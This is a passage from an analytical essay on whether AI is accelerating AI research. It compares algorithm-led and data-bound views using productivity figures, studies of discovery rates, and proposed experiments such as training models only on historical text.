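| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, and most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 cut the loss by 0.028 but gained only 10 points. OpenAI's models therefore became much more capable even in the years when pretraining barely improved. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed that progress, and might now overestimate the progress made in 2026.

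Claude models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. They came out between June 2024 and February 2025, so scores rose by about 15 points a year. This matches Anthropic's slope before the break, which weakens nostalgebraist's account a little. Training after pretraining was already producing gains at the old pace, so for reinforcement learning to explain the faster pace, Anthropic would have had to expand it sharply in late 2025, not merely discover it. It may have done so. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning now takes too large a share of training computation for companies to double that share again. If so, this source of acceleration would soon run out.

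The effects of data, computation and algorithms are also hardest to separate in reinforcement learning. More of this training requires more chips, more tasks with verifiers and a training method that stays stable for longer. Any mixture of these could explain the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Kaplan gives two more reasons not to rely on loss alone. A developer can shift the loss by changing the mix of training text or the format of the test. And if companies agreed to a limit on loss, as Pachocki proposes, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

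### Eight times the code

The largest numbers for AI's help come from counting code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. In a test of optimizing a program, Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up, compared with 4-fold for skilled people.

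Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. For example, an AI may write forty lines where a person would have written ten.

Eight times as much good code would produce less than eight times as much research, because researchers also read, plan, argue and wait. Thomas Kwa converts one into the other in a July note collected in METR's *Notes* (2026). If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each input counts equally, as in Cotra's formula, the researcher's output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. This estimate also depends on its assumptions. If researchers had to do the same mix of work as before, and AI only made the coding eight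 times as fast, they would finish the work 1.8 times as fast.

Carrying Kwa's figure through Cotra's steps shows how a big number shrinks:

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 |
| Work done per researcher | 2.8 |
| Software progress, with experiments growing as before | 1.7 |
| Overall progress in capabilities | 1.3 to 1.45 |

The last line is close to METR's 1.4 for all developers and below its 1.9 for Anthropic. The agreement with 1.4 may well be luck, since the calculation leaves out any help AI gives outside coding and treats every line of AI-written code as equal to a human-written one. But it shows that an eightfold increase in code is compatible with a modest speedup.

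Surveys don't settle how much AI is speeding up research. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, which is a reason for caution about the 12-fold figure that Cotra cites in support. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a true fourfold gain would be alarming, and that companies' evidence on acceleration was "extremely limited" and could easily be better. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since begun to publish estimates of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its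 agents and how it uses its computing power.

OpenAI describes a similar gap. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents do three days' work for every day worked by one of its human researchers. But OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

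More experiments would normally be better evidence that AI is speeding up research than more code, since experiments show whether an idea works. They can be weaker evidence when agents run them, because an agent can launch a hundred runs that a good researcher would have known to skip. Prime Intellect's agents needed about 10,000 runs to cut 2% from a NanoGPT record.

### Counting what research produces

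Counting discoveries measures research progress more directly than counting code does. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. The number of recorded discoveries can't rise just because an AI writes longer programs, and no company controls all of the records.

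The count is also a weak measure because it goes up if more people look, if they look for easier things, or if a company spends money on a field. OpenAI's October release added hundreds of results in mathematics in a single day, mostly because the company had run its models on so many open problems. That is a real acceleration in mathematics, but it is weak evidence about AI research, where no proof checker can tell good training methods from bad. Algorithms is the most relevant of the three fields, but it is also the one where AI companies are most likely to keep their discoveries secret.

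In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. To compare a model with skilled people, testers need people to do the same tasks. This is manageable when a task takes an hour, but slow and expensive when it takes a week. The questions that matter most to acceleration, such as which research direction will succeed, may take a year to answer, and there is no agreed way to score the answers.

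OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from November, still describes its agents' performance as uneven. If choosing what to work on limits progress, agents could keep producing more code and running more experiments for some time with much less effect on the pace of discovery.

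## What observations would tell the two views apart?

Faster AI progress fits both views, because better algorithms, new RL environments and demonstrations from paid experts can all produce it. Reed even grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may automate AI research, and denies only that it would soon become skilled at everything else.

Most figures on AI use don't help distinguish the two views either. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% six months earlier. That is a large increase, but it doesn't show whether the resulting models improved through algorithms or data.

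An observation separates two views only if one of them makes it much more likely than the other does. Suppose faster progress has a 90% chance on the algorithm-led view and a 70% chance on the data-bound view. Somebody who began undecided should then move from 50% to 56% in favour of the algorithm-led view. A result with chances of 60% and 10% would move the same person to 86%. These are some candidates for such a result:

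| Test | Algorithm-led prediction | Data-bound prediction | What could mislead | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on text from before a date, then ask for later discoveries | Better learners reach more of them from the same text | Better learners barely help | Leaked later text, hints, hindsight in grading | Yes, with weak models |
| Teach a new technique from a few documents | Each generation of models needs fewer | Skill stays low without a large body of examples | Resemblance to older techniques | In part |
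| Develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, then use it on unfamiliar real ones | Most of the gain carries over | Test scores rise, but real work hardly improves | Tasks that pretraining already covered | Apparently not |
| Cut the outside checks in a self-training loop | A small share is enough | The share needed grows with difficulty | Gains that only bring out old knowledge | Only in small pieces |
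| Track the lag between checkable and uncheckable work | It shrinks | It stays long or grows | Uneven scoring | Early results only |
| Track the human data bought per new skill | It falls steeply | It stays level or rises | Secrecy, and buying the easy skills first | No public figures |

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory is a good choice because most of its ingredients were already in print. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's laws allow.

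*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives another reason for the choice. Few observations bore on the theory, so Einstein can't have found it by generalising from many examples. He couldn't have deduced its axioms either, since deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy calls the missing step abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain observations, and argues that language models are structurally incapable of it. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions.

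Small versions of the experiment exist. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an account of a report in *Nature*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it did not develop this idea. Most of its answers merely imitated the physics prose of the period.

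A failure like this is poor evidence for the data-bound view, because the models are weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
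| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Hla's GPT-1900 does no better than chance on science questions for schoolchildren. Some of the questions are unfair to a model from 1900, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a second model on the modern web, with the same design and amount of computation as their 1930 model. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap between the two models' scores. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

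There is also far less old text. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, and Qwen3 on about 140 times as many. *GPT-1905*, a model related to Hla's, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before Einstein's first great papers. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Later text also leaks into the training data. Talkie can state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name some of the laws he signed. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their scans, but say that it is hard to remove all later text. Fine-tuning can also introduce modern material, because the example conversations usually come from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted only answers made of words from a passage written before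 1913, plus a short list of common function words.

Leaks will matter more as learning algorithms improve, so the text will have to be cleaner. An algorithm that needs few examples could learn a great deal from one stray footnote about curved spacetime.

Grading the answers is also difficult, because "independent pulses" looks like a discovery to a reader who has heard of photons. If a researcher collects a thousand answers and picks the one that sounds like Einstein, the researcher has done the hardest part, which is recognizing the right idea.

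A fairer design would train two models on the same old text, one with an ordinary learning algorithm and the other with a much better one, and count how many later discoveries each reaches. The list should include discoveries of different kinds. The two views disagree about those that needed reasoning but no new observations, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which Levine and colleagues suggest as a target. Both views predict that the models would fail to discover that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it, because nobody could have deduced this from the text of 1930.

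The same design would show whether a failure came from the learner or from the text. In another experiment that 张 describes, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The right law could be found from the data, so this failure points to the learning algorithm.

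*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the text to matter more. A discovery is absent from the training data, so a model can reach it only by giving some probability to statements it has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, sets that probability equal to the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 observations occur only once, the probability is about 5%. But most unseen statements are false, and the paper finds that even its frontier of plausible conjectures doesn't fully separate discoveries from errors, so someone still has to test them.

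AI research may offer a better target than physics because a model could test its own ideas, so no grader would need to recognise the right answer. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because others had already seen the uses of attention, its main component. A model with a 2015 cutoff could propose designs, train small versions and measure the results. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with a cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024. The largest has only 4 billion weights, which is probably too small, but the training text exists.

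### A new technique, a few documents

Researchers could now test Davidson's prediction of a paradigm tax. They could give a model one paper, then three, then thirty, about a technique too new to appear in its training data, and measure how well it uses the technique each time. They would then repeat the test with an equally difficult technique that has a large literature. The size of the tax is the number of documents at which the two scores meet. On the algorithm-led view, that number should fall quickly from one generation of models to the next.

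The task has to require using the technique, because explaining it is easier than using it. As Forethought points out, understanding an idea deeply is harder than coming across it, and physicists today understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

An experiment with Talkie provides a crude first result. Levine and colleagues showed it a few short programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its cutoff, and asked it to write others. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved far fewer than its modern twin, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Its best answer was a decoder for a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, which it wrote by changing a plus to a minus in the encoder it was given. Larger models trained on old text did better, but the improvement was slow.

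That slightly favours the data-bound view, since the twin's advantage came mainly from training on code. But a 13-billion-weight model trained on text that never mentions computers is very different from a frontier model given a paper about a new kind of attention, because the frontier model has already learned many related techniques. This also makes the test hard to interpret, since a "new" technique may be mostly old ones rearranged.

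*InquiTree* (2026) tests stronger models by turning 30 scientific papers into step-by-step investigations for AI agents. It compares the agents' performance on papers published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. The agents did worse on the later papers, and *InquiTree* concludes that current models are "powerful retrieval and synthesis engines" without robust powers of extrapolation. But the later papers may be harder, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates.

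Comparing two models with different training cutoffs could separate these explanations. Suppose the newer model beats the older one by 10 points on papers published before both cutoffs, and by 25 points on papers published between them. The 10 points are general improvement, and the other 15 are roughly what the newer model gained from training on text about the work. If those 15 points shrank with each generation, models would be getting better at working without prior literature.

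### From practice tasks to real ones

Davidson's plan to develop a learning algorithm on a few digital tasks and keep only what transfers would also test the two views. Testers should measure learning speed, in examples or hours of practice, and ignore the final score.

They could then compare the gains. Suppose a new algorithm needs ten times fewer examples on the tasks where its designers developed it. If it needs eight times fewer to learn the wholesaler's accounts, then measured in doublings, about 90% of the gain has carried over. If it needs only 1.2 times fewer, 8% of the gain has carried over. Davidson expects something like the first result and Reed something like the second.

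The comparison is fair only if the designers freeze the algorithm before they see the real tasks, and if somebody else picks those tasks. It also needs a model whose pretraining left out the subject, or the test will measure what the model has already read. The real tasks should include some with slow feedback, because an algorithm that learns bookkeeping software in an hour may still need three months to find out which customers pay late.

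Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes a version that is easier to run, timing how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. People do this well, but current models don't. He also proposes training an AI on text up to 1700 and seeing how fast it works out general relativity. This second test is much too hard to be useful. In 1700 nobody had noticed Mercury's extra drift or written down the laws of electromagnetism, so we could infer almost nothing from a failure about how well the AI learns.

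Reed argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies should already have shown it more convincingly, so he treats the lack of such results as evidence that it doesn't. That is a fair point about current methods, though companies have commercial reasons to keep their best evidence private.

### How little outside checking is enough?

Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how much outside signal a self-training loop needs to keep improving. Researchers could measure this by running the same loop several times, with a trusted outside check on all, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or none of the model's answers and an internal judge for the rest. Each run would need to last fifty rounds or more, because most published loops stop while the gains are still coming from knowledge the model had at the start. Researchers would then look for the smallest share of checked answers that still produces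 progress in the final rounds.

There is a reason to expect that share to rise as tasks get harder. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and suppose a judge gives the correct verdict with probability a, whether the attempt is right or wrong. Among the attempts it accepts, the share that are really right is

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.8, 63% of the answers the judge accepts are right. On harder problems, where p is 0.1, only 31% are. The judge would have to be right 94% of the time to get back to 63%. So a judge whose accuracy stays the same gets less useful as the loop moves to harder tasks. R-Zero's labels deteriorated in much this way.

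The two views differ on whether the judge can improve fast enough without more outside checks. J-Zero's judge did for ten rounds. If a similar loop kept improving for a hundred rounds with, say, one outside check per thousand answers, it would be hard to argue that the supply of real-world data sets the pace of improvement, at least for that kind of task. If every attempt needed more checks as it got further from human work, Reed would have a strong case.

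Published work does little to tell the two views apart, because nearly all of the 1,250 papers Chen and colleagues surveyed study systems in which a fixed outside standard defines what counts as better and a person audits the outcome. They also point out that a verifier can't determine which questions are worth answering, so a self-improvement loop might need very few checks and still depend on people to choose its questions.

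### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

The last two tests in the table don't require a special experiment. One is to track how long open-ended skills lag behind checkable ones. For example, if models match experts at well-defined programming tasks two years before they match them at running a whole research project, the lag is two years.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. The researchers had asked frontier agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. The researchers take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models.

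Repeating the review with new batches of papers would make it much more valuable, because one round of rejections shows a gap but can't show that it is growing. Coding and research papers are also scored differently. A model's score on a coding test can rise from 20% to 80%, while a reviewer only accepts or rejects, so a paper could improve a great deal before the verdict changed. Reviewers could fix part of this by ranking each new batch against the old ones without knowing which papers are new.

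Some evidence points the other way. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, the historian Humphries (2026) says that OpenAI's newest model can research open historical problems from start to finish, including forming the hypotheses. History usually depends on judgement, so this looks like progress on open-ended work. But in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026), another historian impressed by the latest models, says that a historical problem suits them if experts have already identified it, the sources are digital and, above all, a proposed answer can be proved or disproved. Problems that meet these conditions are closer to mathematics than to most historical writing.

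A long lag wouldn't settle the dispute by itself, since Davidson also expects AI to be uneven at first. How the lag closes matters more. It would support the algorithm-led view if models improved at open-ended work without anyone paying for examples of it, and the data-bound view if they improved one field at a time, each after a burst of spending on experts in that field.

The amount of human data bought per new skill is therefore also worth tracking. Reed quotes Zhengdong Wang's remark that "we used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale" but that researchers now have to work for each one. Mechanize's figure of a week of an engineer's time per failure is one such measure. Total spending is a bad substitute. If a company pays $1 billion for 1,000 skills and later $2 billion for 10,000, its spending doubles but the cost per skill drops from $1 million to $200,000. Outsiders can see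 roughly what the companies spend but don't know how many skills they get for it, and there is no agreed definition of a single skill.

### Patel changes his forecast

Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed sides. He once put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast, and expected models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

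Mathematics was a large part of why Patel changed his mind. Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that know so much about so many fields don't connect ideas from different ones and make discoveries. By the autumn of 2026, models were doing this in hundreds of proofs. Patel had named the missing ability in advance, so its appearance justified some change in his views.

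It is less clear that Reed should have changed his view about the need for data. Mathematics has an unusually complete written record, and proofs can be checked with very little computation and without waiting for experiments. Reed had already said that AI does best where the text is the work itself. The proofs went much further than most people on either side expected, which is good evidence that computation can get a great deal out of existing knowledge, but not evidence about knowledge that nobody has written down.

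Mathematics is unusual because a proof can be verified before anyone understands it, whereas an auditor could hardly sign a set of accounts without understanding them. Lean has verified the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but according to Humphries, human experts have yet to understand it.

Success at proofs also doesn't cover the whole of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. New concepts are much harder to check than proofs. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discuss how it can take a century to verify that a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile.

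Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any such ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works, and can test one by running it. So he has largely kept his old opinion of today's models, and still says that GPT-6 can't do his video editing. But he now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to fix the models' poor learning along the way.

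Patel therefore treats mathematics as a test of whether AI can do AI research. The test is reasonable but overstates AI's ability, because Lean can check a proof conclusively, while a small training run is only a noisy guide to a large one. Cindy Wu objected in a reply to him that most of the work is choosing a measure nobody can game, and that this takes data. Patel answered that pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without knowing any other subject. His study with Han supports this for pretraining, but it didn't cover the demonstrations and environments that companies buy from experts.

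Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is familiar with the same mathematics but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AIs with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data could keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, and he thinks there is too little evidence to be highly confident that they could. In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. He expects data inefficiency to "melt away" once progress speeds up.

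Waiting to see whether an explosion happens by 2029 would be a weak test of the two views. If Kokotajlo's probability is 55% and Erdil's is 20%, an observer who initially trusts them equally should still give Kokotajlo's view a 36% chance of being the better one if no explosion happens, and Erdil's a 27% chance if one does. The lack of an explosion could also be due to a shortage of chips, in which case it would be little evidence about the role of data.

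Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both could come true on either view, since a company could achieve them by collecting vast amounts of data on game play and laundry folding. They would bear on the dispute only if someone recorded how many hours of practice the AI needed for each new game or garment.
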